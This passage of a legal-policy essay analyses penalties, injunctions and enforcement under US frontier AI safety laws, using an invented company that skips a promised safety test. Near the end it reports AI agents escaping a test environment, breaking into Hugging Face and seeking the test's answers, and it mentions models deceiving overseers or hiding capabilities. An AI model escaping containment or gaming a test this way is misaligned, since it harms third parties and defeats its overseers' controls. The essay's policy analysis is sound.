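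Legislatures can specify in the text how penalties for multiple violations add up. The federal Clean Water Act sets its civil penalties per day for each violation. Under SB 1047, companies that run large computing clusters would have owed up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations, which would have taken about a hundred violations to reach. For developers, SB 1047 had the same ambiguity as New York's act, but far more money was at stake with a $1 billion model. Two violations in one lawsuit could have cost $200 million or $400 million, depending on what "subsequent" meant.

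### What to base the penalty on

A clear advantage of SB 1047's use of training cost was that the penalty depended on the model and not on the rest of the company's business. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. The EU's maximum penalty of three per cent of revenue would be $10.5 billion, whether the violation concerned Google's most important model or a minor one.

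The cost is hard to work out. SB 1047 used average market prices for cloud computing, so a company that owned its chips could not claim that its computing had been nearly free. But cloud providers charge their largest customers much less than the list price, and prices can change during a months-long training run. Inside Global Tech notes that the $100 million threshold relied on the developer's reasonable assessment of the cost, using prices at the start of training. The penalty clause referred to prices "at the time of training" and did not mention the developer's assessment, so a court could have arrived at a different cost for the same model.

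A developer could also reduce the cost on which the penalty is based, for example through distillation, which means training a cheap model to imitate an expensive one. The RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, and 10% of $5 million is only $500,000. SB 1047 had a similar weakness with fine-tuned models, which it covered if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million, as the law firm Pillsbury (2024) explains. The bill didn't make clear whether the cost of the original model would also count towards the penalty. If it didn't count, the maximum penalties for the cheapest of these models would have been about $1 million and $3 million, the same as in New York and Illinois now.

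Revenue is easier to establish because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, and auditors check it. It also tracks the gain from a violation fairly well. A five-week head start is worth more to a company with more customers, so a penalty based on revenue rises with the incentive to break the law.

Fast growth weakens that link. The EU bases the maximum fine on turnover from the preceding financial year, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, a twelfth of what it was a year later. Over a full year, 3% of revenue would be $168 million at the 2025 rate and about $2 billion at the 2026 rate. If "preceding" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, a growing company that prolongs an investigation will raise its maximum fine.

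Revenue has little connection with danger. A laboratory with no products or revenue can build a dangerous model, which is why the EU's €15 million alternative is useful. A penalty based purely on revenue would have the same two problems that California's expert working group saw in using company size to decide whom a law covers. The group warned that size-based rules can miss small developers of risky models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and can catch huge companies in other industries that are only trying AI out.

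Fixed sums are the easiest penalties to apply and the hardest for a company to manipulate, except by arguing over the number of violations. But SB 53's $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and less than 0.002% for one earning at Anthropic's recent rate. The penalty therefore has the least effect on the companies with the most advanced models. SB 53 also does not adjust the penalty for inflation, although SB 1047 did adjust its cost threshold.

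Daily penalties suit violations that continue until the company acts, such as failing to register or refusing to hand over documents. New York's penalty for a missing registration is $1,000 a day, a trivial amount. The EU's Digital Services Act allows serious daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover, which would be about $270,000 a day for Tarnhill.

A daily penalty could work for a skipped test too, if the law treated the violation as continuing until the company ran the test or withdrew the model. Tarnhill's $50 million gain comes to about $1.4 million for each day of its head start. If Tarnhill had a one-in-four chance of having to pay, the daily penalty would have to be more than $5.7 million. A company that corrected its mistake quickly would owe less, so the law would not need a grace period.

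A legislature could also base the maximum penalty on what a company gains by breaking the law. US federal criminal law lets courts fine an offender up to twice its gain from the offence or twice the loss it caused. By Becker's reasoning, a fine of twice the gain deters only if the chance of paying it is above one-half, so a frontier AI law would need a higher multiple. The gain is hard to prove, because nobody can observe what Tarnhill would have earned if it had waited. A maximum based on gain would therefore work best as an alternative to a percentage of revenue, with the court applying whichever is higher.

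### When training gets cheaper

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave figures that undermine training cost as a measure of importance. The measure seemed natural in 2024, when developers improved their models mostly by spending more on training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of the computing involved have typically been too high.

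If Tarnhill's 3 × 10^26 operations cost $1 billion, 10^26 operations would cost about $333 million at the same price. For a model trained with fewer operations than that, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would be less than $33 million, or a little over four hours of Anthropic's recent revenue. So penalties based on training cost shrink as training becomes more efficient, even while models become more capable and companies richer.

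The penalty could shrink quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, a capability that costs $1 billion to train this year would cost about $167 million next year, and the 10% penalty would fall from $100 million to about $17 million. Developers may spend the savings on better models, which would keep the penalty from falling for their largest models, but competitors who reach last year's level for less money would still face the smaller penalty.

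A worse problem is that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are below the American legal threshold and may fall outside the law altogether. New York and Illinois count fine-tuning and later training towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. But a model whose total is still below the threshold is not a "frontier model", and the duty to have a safety framework does not cover it. A developer that skipped tests on such a model would normally face no penalty, whatever the statutory maximum.

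A company with at least one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer and must keep a framework for that model. If the framework also makes promises about smaller models, an attorney general could argue that breaking those promises counts as failing to comply with "its own" framework. A court might well disagree, and a cautious company would leave smaller models out of its framework. The EU is better placed to cover smaller models, because it presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations and can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

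Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Much of it goes into experiments rather than the final training run. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 based penalties on the whole cost of developing a model except labour, which would probably have included some of that spending. The narrower base in the final text was easier to calculate but has become less suitable over time. Revenue now looks like the most durable base that legislatures have tried, combined with a fixed minimum penalty for companies with little revenue.

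### Would customers punish the company anyway?

Defenders of low penalties can argue that bad publicity deters companies more than the penalty does. A court finding that a company lied about its safety tests would make headlines, and the company could lose customers, employees and investors worth far more than $1 million. If *R* is the value of that loss, a company complies when *p × (F + R) > g*. With two violations and a $2 million penalty, *R* would have to exceed $198 million for Tarnhill to comply.

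Such losses do occur. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), by John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, examined the share prices of companies punished by British financial regulators and found that the reputational damage was nearly nine times as large as the fines. But this damage appeared only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, and the market hardly reacted when the victims were third parties. Similarly, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, found that polluters' share prices fell by about as much as their legal penalties and clean-up costs would explain, with little sign of reputational damage.

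Skipping a test for catastrophic risk is more like polluting than like cheating a customer, because it mostly endangers strangers, while customers get a better model five weeks sooner. Corporate buyers might react more strongly to a company that hid a security weakness, since their own systems could be at risk, and they might also stop believing its other promises. Reputation is therefore probably quite a good deterrent to lying about security, but a rather poor one to breaking promises about biological weapons.

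Customers may never learn that a test was missing unless a state investigates and proves its case, so the threat of reputational damage can add to enforcement but not replace it. A low maximum penalty makes this worse, because a company can settle cheaply without admitting anything.

### Penalties and honest reporting

Fear of penalties can lead companies to hide their failures, and larger penalties increase the temptation. Suppose Tarnhill has an incident that it must report to California, and the report would reveal the skipped test. If Tarnhill reports, it should expect to owe up to $1 million for the broken promise. If it keeps quiet, it has a one-in-four chance of owing up to $2 million, since failing to report is also a violation. At those maximums, keeping quiet would cost Tarnhill $500,000 on average, which is $500,000 less than reporting. If every penalty were 200 times as high,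 keeping quiet would save it $100 million on average.

A discount for companies that report, like the leniency that pilots receive, can remove the temptation to stay silent. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that such a discount need not weaken deterrence. A company that reports should pay slightly less than silence would cost it on average. With a penalty of $200 million for the broken promise and another $200 million for concealment, silence costs Tarnhill $100 million on average. If the state charged it $75 million for reporting the breach, Tarnhill would save money by reporting. It would still have done better to wait for the test, because it gained only $50 million by not waiting.

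With a maximum penalty of $1 million, any discount big enough to encourage reporting leaves the penalty even further below the gain from breaking the law.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has followed a similar approach since the 1990s. If a company finds its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60, the agency can waive the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the offence, but it can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. Separating the two parts of the penalty in this way would work well for frontier AI. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 contain no explicit discount for companies that report their own violations, although a judge could consider such a report when deciding how severe a violation was.

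### The constitutional ceiling

The constitutional ban on excessive fines also applies to the states, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). A fine is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportionate to the offence, a standard the Court set in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. The Court would not let the government keep all of the money, because it was legal and his only crime was failing to report it.

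That case should worry anyone who wants very large penalties for breaking disclosure rules, because most violations of the frontier AI laws are failures to publish, report or tell the truth. A court would almost certainly reject a $200 million penalty for filing a document a week late. Tarnhill behaved much worse, deliberately breaking a safety promise and then misleading the public about it.

California's courts decide whether a penalty is excessive by considering how blameworthy the defendant was, how the penalty relates to the harm, what penalties similar laws impose, and whether the defendant can pay. The state's supreme court set out these factors in 2005, in a case about the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds giving away cigarettes. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty partly because it was less than 1% of the company's net worth.

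Under these standards, Tarnhill could challenge a $200 million penalty, but the state would have some chance of defending it. Tarnhill was plainly to blame, and it could pay, since the sum is a tenth of its annual revenue. It would argue that nobody was hurt. The state could reply that the law exists to prevent catastrophes, and that the penalty is four times what Tarnhill gained because three in four violations go unpunished. A legislature that wanted high maximums could strengthen that reply by putting the reasoning in the statute and reserving the largest sums for knowing violations, as California's July 2025 tiers did. The state would have the most difficulty with the comparison with similar laws, especially as more legislatures copy the $1 million figure.

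## When a court could stop training or operation

Tarnhill, the invented company, would not wait five weeks for its promised test just to avoid a maximum penalty of $1 million. It probably would wait if an injunction barred the release until the laboratory had finished, because it could no longer pay a small sum and go ahead. But a mistaken injunction can cost a company far more than any penalty in the enacted state laws, so judges are careful about granting injunctions before a trial.

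### What a judge can order, and when

A temporary restraining order covers the first days of a dispute. A California judge can issue one after hearing from only the state if serious harm might occur before a hearing. The judge must then hold the hearing within 15 days, or 22 with good cause. At that hearing, the state asks for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial. The judge decides mainly on written statements, before either side has seen most of the other's evidence. A permanent injunction is part of the final judgment, once the state has proved its case, but the court can change it later.

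For AI, the preliminary injunction matters most. A trial might begin a year or two after Tarnhill released its model, and by then the company would probably have replaced it. A permanent injunction also has to prevent some future violation. If Tarnhill had run the missing test in the meantime, the judge might find no future violation to prevent.

The cost of an order depends on what it requires.

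| Order | Main cost to the developer | Can the court undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training | Idle chips and a later release | Almost entirely |
| Withdraw a model | Lost revenue and stranded customers | Yes, though some customers may not return |
| Add safeguards | Engineering time, and harmless requests that the model now refuses | Yes |
| Delete the weights | The whole cost of training again | No |

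Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. After a pause they can resume from the latest one and lose perhaps a few hours of work, so the main harm is delay. Withdrawing a model already in use also hurts customers who have built products on it. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

Deleting a model's weights would rarely make sense before a trial, because it would destroy the evidence and a judge could get most of the protection by ordering the developer to keep the weights offline. The best argument for deletion is that someone could steal the weights as long as a copy exists.

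California's rules on appeals also affect the choice. An appeal automatically suspends an order to do something, but an order not to do something normally stays in force. Tarnhill could therefore postpone an order to add safeguards or delete weights by appealing, but not an order to keep an unreleased model off the market. Lawyers could argue that an order to take down a model people already use is of either kind, which gives the state a good reason to sue before release.

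### SB 1047's changing clause

The California Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, and the orders a court could make changed during that period.

| Version | Orders named | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| March | Injunction, deletion, full shutdown | Harm or imminent danger |
| April | The same | Harm or imminent danger for injunctions and deletion; none stated for shutdown |
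| June | The same | As in April, with the kinds of harm listed and extra limits for violations before 2026 |
| July | Modification, full shutdown, deletion | Harm or imminent danger |
| August (final) | "Injunctive or declaratory relief" | None |

The entry for March follows the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, which applied the condition to every order, including a shutdown. The April text of the bill, however, attached the condition only to the paragraph on injunctions and deletion, and listed a full shutdown in the next paragraph, alongside damages. This may have been a drafting accident, but the California Legislature kept the arrangement in June. It also added that, for violations before 2026, a court could not shut down a model that presented no imminent threat, a rule that would have been unnecessary if the general condition already covered shutdowns. Read literally,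 the June draft would have let a court shut down a harmless model from 2026 on, but not order its deletion.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still said that the condition covered everything, and that the bill's author had agreed to keep working on the enforcement provisions. By July, according to Foley & Lardner, the bill treated all of these orders as injunctive relief.

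The August text named no particular order and dropped the harm condition for injunctions discussed earlier. Legislators removed the words "shutdown" and "deletion", but courts would probably still have had both powers. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains an injunction as an order to "modify or cease" behaviour, which easily covers a shutdown. Deletion would have been more doubtful, because a developer could have pointed to the word's removal, while the state could have relied on a clause allowing "any other relief that the court deems appropriate".

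The duties the clause would enforce also changed, and this affected training more than the changes to the list of orders did. The April draft forbade developers to start training a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The final bill restricted only the use and release of dangerous models, with an exception for training and evaluating them. A court could still have stopped a training run, but the model's danger alone would not have been enough. The state would have had to identify a lapse in precautions, such as weak cybersecurity or an inadequate safety protocol.

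SB 1047 would also have made an order to stop easier to carry out. Before training a covered model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down promptly. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same ability for customers using enough computing power to train such a model. If a developer ignored a court order, the judge could then have directed the cluster operator to carry out the shutdown. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 contain neither requirement.

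### The enacted state laws

None of the three enacted laws expressly lets an attorney general seek an injunction to enforce the main safety duties. SB 53's penalty section provides only for civil penalties.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 let the attorney general seek injunctive or declaratory relief as well as penalties. It also barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions, and neither of the act's penalty sections, 1427 and 1428, now mentions an injunction.

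Section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, provides only for civil penalties, not court orders to stop training or operation. The General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from May, also lacks a court-order clause, so legislators did not remove one in the last weeks of negotiation.

Illinois and New York both ban developing or running a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This rule would suit an injunction because a judge could easily tell whether a company had filed. But the company could end the order by filing the statement, so the rule gives the states no way to stop a dangerous model whose developer has filed.

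### General laws that fill the gap

Section 30 of the Illinois act preserves "rights or remedies under existing law", and SB 53 has a similar clause. An attorney general can therefore sue under older statutes that do provide for injunctions, as California has done against OpenAI.

California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and courts have long treated a violation of almost any other law as "unlawful" under it. If Tarnhill doesn't follow its framework, it violates SB 53, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop that violation under the Unfair Competition Law. Tarnhill would reply that legislators put an injunction clause in SB 1047 but left it out of SB 53, so they cannot have meant the state to get injunctions through another statute. The state seems to have the better argument, because remedies under the Unfair Competition Law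 add to those in other laws unless a statute expressly says otherwise, and SB 53 limits only who may recover its penalties.

New York's attorney general has a similar power under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law. On five days' notice, the attorney general can ask a court to stop "repeated" or "persistent" fraud or illegality in business. The statute's definition of "repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, so skipping a single test could qualify if the model is released to many people. The best-known case is the fraud suit against Donald Trump and his companies. In August 2025 an appeals court threw out a penalty of about half a billion dollars in that case as excessive, but left the trial court's injunctions in place.

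Illinois has a weaker legal basis for stopping training or operation. Its Consumer Fraud Act authorises injunctions against unfair and deceptive practices, but does not make every breach of another law a violation. Tarnhill's false statement about its testing would fall under the act. However, a court might only order the company to correct the statement, and the state would have to explain why the model should also go offline.

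### The test for a preliminary injunction

When a private party asks for a preliminary injunction, a California judge considers how likely that party is to win and how much granting or refusing the order would harm each side. A strong case on one point can make up for a weaker one on the other.

A public body seeking an injunction gets more favourable treatment under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). Imperial County accused a company of disposing of hazardous waste that the company's land-use permit did not allow. The county's ordinance specifically provided for injunctions, so the California Supreme Court reasoned that county legislators had already decided that violations harmed the public and that an injunction was a suitable response.

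Under this test, the public body must first show a reasonable probability that it will win. If it does, the court presumes that refusing the order would harm the public more than granting it would harm the defendant. The court then normally grants the order unless the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. If the defendant shows this, the judge compares the actual harm to each side, taking into account how likely the public body is to win.

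The presumption depends on a law that specifically authorises injunctions. A clause in SB 53 authorising them would have settled the point, but the act has none. California can still sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which does authorise injunctions, and courts have applied the *IT Corp.* test to cases under it. But Tarnhill could argue that a general business statute is little evidence of whether legislators thought frontier AI developers should face injunctions.

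Federal courts are more demanding. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to succeed, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency must normally meet the same test. A federal AI regulator that had to go to court would therefore lack the presumption that California's attorney general enjoys, unless Congress clearly provided otherwise. A state's suit under its own law usually stays in state court.

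California's case against Uber and Lyft shows how a court order can work against large technology companies. In May 2020, the attorney general and three cities sued the companies for treating their drivers as independent contractors. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in August, and an appeals court upheld it in October, giving little weight to the cost of obeying the law. But the order never took effect, because the courts had suspended it during the appeal and voters approved a ballot measure in November that exempted the companies.

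### Part-way through a training run

Suppose Tarnhill is training its next model. In its framework, Tarnhill promised to stop halfway and let the outside laboratory test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Tarnhill trains past the halfway point without stopping. An engineer tells the attorney general, who asks a California court for a preliminary injunction under the Unfair Competition Law.

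The state can probably prove the violation, since the judge only has to compare the framework with the training records. If the court applies the *IT Corp.* presumption, Tarnhill then has to show grave harm, and it will point to its financial losses. If the run costs $1 billion in computing power over 100 days, a 30-day pause with idle chips wastes $300 million. Tarnhill valued its earlier head start at about $1.4 million a day, so releasing a month later costs about another $43 million. But Tarnhill could avoid most of the $300 million loss by using the chips for other work during the pause, so a judge should ask about this before accepting that figure.

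If the harm to Tarnhill is grave enough, the state needs evidence of actual danger. The model is unfinished and has no customers, so the risks come from theft, from employees using it, and from the model breaking out during a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Tests of earlier checkpoints or of Tarnhill's previous model would help the state, although an unfinished model's results may understate what the finished one can do. Tarnhill holds nearly all of this evidence. The best evidence is missing because Tarnhill skipped the test, and a judge could reasonably count that against the company.

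At a cost of $343 million, the pause is worth it if the test it allows lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by at least 0.34 percentage points. If Tarnhill can use its chips elsewhere, the cost falls and about 0.04 points is enough. No judge will calculate the probability of a disaster that precisely, but the comparison explains why a short, fixed-length order is much easier to justify than one that lasts until trial.

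The judge also has to understand the evidence. Each side will bring an expert, and the experts will probably disagree about what a partly trained model can do. California judges can appoint a neutral expert. In this case the simplest solution is to have the laboratory run the promised test, since Tarnhill itself chose that laboratory to assess the risk.

A court could also issue a narrower order that let training continue but required Tarnhill to keep the model off the internet and away from employees' ordinary work until the test was complete. This would cost the company very little and would deal with most of the danger from internal use, but it would not make the weights harder to steal. If the state's main evidence was of poor security, a full pause would do more good, because each further day of training makes the weights more valuable to a thief.

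### An order that a company can obey

An injunction has to set out what a company must do clearly enough that its employees can obey and a judge can tell whether they have, so a court cannot just order Tarnhill to "train safely". The federal rules require the order to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail without referring to another document, so "comply with your framework" would not be enough in a federal court. State judges also reject vague orders.

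Even "stop training" is ambiguous. Tarnhill could call its next step fine-tuning, start a new run from the same checkpoint under another name, or use the half-trained model to teach a smaller one. Illinois's definition of training computation, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, would be a good starting point. A workable order might identify the latest checkpoint and forbid Tarnhill to change its weights or use them or their output to train any other model. It should permit the laboratory's test and end on a fixed date or when the laboratory delivers its report, whichever comes first.

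Someone then has to check that the company is obeying the court's order. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so cluster records and power use would reveal a large run that continued in secret. They would be much less useful for detecting a small fine-tuning job or confirming that a safeguard works. A court needs experts inside the company for those checks. When the US government settled its antitrust case against Microsoft in 2002, the judgment created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code. A similar committee could inspect training records and report to the judge without publishing trade secrets.

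California's penalties for disobeying a court order are small. A company that intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law owes up to $6,000 a day, while Tarnhill gains about $1.4 million a day from an early release. The ordinary fine for contempt of court is at most $1,000. Jail is the serious threat. A court can jail a person for up to five days for each contempt or, if the order requires an act the person can still perform, until they perform it. Few executives would risk jail or the publicity over one release. If the legislature adds an injunction clause to SB 53, it should still add a much larger daily penalty for violating the injunction.

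### Other states and published weights

A judge with authority over a company can order it to act, or stop acting, in other places. If Tarnhill has its headquarters in California, it cannot avoid an injunction just because its chips are in Texas. It is less certain whether California's law applies to training done in Texas. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the state's supreme court refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law to unpaid overtime for work that non-residents did in other states, even though Oracle had its headquarters in California. Tarnhill would cite that case. The state would answer that managers in California decided to skip the test and that the danger extends to Californians.

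California could more easily forbid a developer based elsewhere from selling to Californians than stop it from training a model. A company can block users by location, though some will evade the block with software that hides where they are. A foreign developer with no staff or property in the United States could ignore a court order.

An order to stop operating a model is hardest to enforce when the developer has openly released the weights, because anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines, and an order against the developer does not bind those users. SB 1047's shutdown requirement allowed for this. The bill's June amendments exempted models obtained under open licences, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, and the final text applied the requirement only to copies that the developer controlled.

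If the state sought a court order making websites remove model weights they host, the sites could argue that Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from responsibility for what users publish, bars the order. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court relied on that law when it refused to make the review site Yelp remove posts that a lower court had found defamatory.

### Free-speech objections

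Developers may also argue that an injunction violates the First Amendment, under which courts are especially suspicious of orders that forbid speech in advance. The argument is weak against a pause in training, since a half-trained model inside a company conveys nothing to the public. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing a bookshop that customers used for prostitution, because the order was aimed at the prostitution rather than the books.

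Ordering a company to withdraw a chatbot raises a more serious free-speech objection, because people use chatbots to get information and to write. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as protected speech, but that ruling doesn't bind other courts. An order based on a missing safety test would be easier to defend than one based on what the chatbot tells its users, because the state would not be objecting to any opinion or idea.

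The free-speech objection is strongest when a developer wants to publish its weights. California's supreme court considered a similar dispute in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003). Andrew Bunner had posted a program that broke the encryption on DVDs, and a trial court had ordered him to stop. The supreme court accepted that computer code is speech. But because the order was meant to protect a trade secret rather than suppress a message, it was lawful if it burdened no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. A court would probably apply the same test to an order that barred a developer from publishing weights because of what people could do with them. Preventing mass casualties is a significant interest, so most of the argument would be about whether the weights increased the risk and whether a narrower order would be enough.

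In 2004 an appeals court threw out the injunction against Bunner because so many people had copied the program by then that it was probably no longer secret. An order against publishing weights would have the same problem within hours of a release.

### Deletion orders by the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has made several companies delete models they built with wrongly obtained data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because the company gives up what it gained from breaking the law.

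In 2021 the commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the images its face-recognition system had collected and the models built from them, and to stop using such systems for five years.

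These cases establish that an American authority can require deletion and that companies can carry it out, but they are weak precedents for deleting a frontier model on the grounds that it is dangerous. All three companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether deletion was proportionate. Their models were also far cheaper to replace. Finally, their violations concerned the data itself, so everything they built from that data was a product of the violation. Skipping a test contributed nothing to Tarnhill's model, and a court could remedy that violation by ordering the test.

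In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but not its models. One settlement is limited evidence, but it suggests that both sides may prefer a payment to deletion when a model is worth billions.

### Stopping a model without a court

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, without a court order, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 after only a request from the federal government.

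Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries and people, but they can also be a powerful way to stop a model inside the United States. Giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in California, so a company that cannot check the citizenship of millions of users may have to withdraw the model from everyone. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter, and the requirement takes effect immediately. Wilful violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies.

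This episode answers some of the practical doubts about stopping a model. A major developer withdrew its best models and brought them back within three weeks. The financial damage was also smaller than a company's lawyers might have predicted. Fortune's report on Anthropic's securities filing shows that the company made an operating profit in the second quarter and more than doubled its revenue from the quarter before, although the models were unavailable for the last 19 days. Anthropic had other models to sell and was growing unusually fast, so a smaller company might suffer much more. Still, if a company claims that a short withdrawal would cause irreparable harm, a judge can now compare that claim with one real case.

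This use of export controls is a poor example of how to enforce safety law. The government did not have to prove that Anthropic had broken a safety duty, and no judge weighed the danger against the harm a shutdown would do before the models went offline. An administration could use the same power against a company it disliked, or decline to use it against a dangerous model made by a political ally. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order issued the same month disclaimed any licensing requirement. States could not copy this approach because export controls are a federal power.

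Some other safety laws let officials act quickly, with a court available to correct them. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out at once, and the mine's operator can challenge the order afterwards. In most other workplaces, the federal safety agency has to ask a judge for such an order. A legislature could give an AI regulator a similar but more limited power to suspend a release for 15 days, with a judge's approval required for anything longer. A mistaken suspension would then cost Tarnhill about $21 million, less than half of what it gained by skipping the test.

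## What the first enforcement disputes show

By early December 2026 no court had decided whether a company had broken a frontier AI law. Of the three American state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force. A campaign group had publicly accused OpenAI of violating it on two occasions, but California had announced no enforcement action under it. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over a cyberattack by its AI agents, but under two much older laws.

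### The complaints under SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, made its first complaint in February 2026, days after OpenAI released a coding model. In the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. The rating came from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal system for classifying dangerous abilities.

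Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence, so it had relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

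A court would have to decide what OpenAI's promise meant, whereas Tarnhill, the invented company that skipped a test, had made a clear one. OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might not protect it, because SB 53's good-faith defence covers false statements but not failures to follow a framework. It is hard to predict how a judge would read an unclear framework, because a framework under SB 53 has something in common with both a contract and a law that imposes penalties. Courts often read an unclear contract term against whoever wrote it, but they tend to read an unclear penalty law in the defendant's favour.

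Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The second complaint came in September. In May OpenAI had published a new document as its official framework under SB 53. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But its reports on GPT-5.6 in June and July and on GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year.

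OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and had given Astra the framework's highest cybersecurity rating, "critical".

For cyberattacks, the missing tier may be little more than a missing label, because the new document's top tier is worded almost the same as the "critical" rating. Loss of control is a more serious omission because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory".

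OpenAI may have more trouble with a separate duty in SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. OpenAI arguably failed to publish its tiers if it assigned them privately, or failed to follow its framework if it never assigned any. Its best answer is probably that the evaluations it did publish satisfied both duties.

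Anthropic, like OpenAI, has one safety policy for itself and another for the law. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a much thinner document for SB 53 just before the law took effect, and kept its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, which campaigns on this issue, but SB 53 does give companies a reason to promise less.

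### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models when AI agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to Xinhua. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on any other customer-facing models, datasets or software.

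The company's logs contain about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and published a longer account in late August. It acknowledged that its models had got past the controls meant to isolate them, and said it had since strengthened its test environments and monitoring.

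The incident revived the February dispute. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misbehaving models used on a large scale inside the company, the same safeguards at issue in the Midas Project's first complaint. Nobody has established that these safeguards would have prevented the break-in, but the state would have been asking about them five months earlier if it had followed up that complaint in February.

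### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

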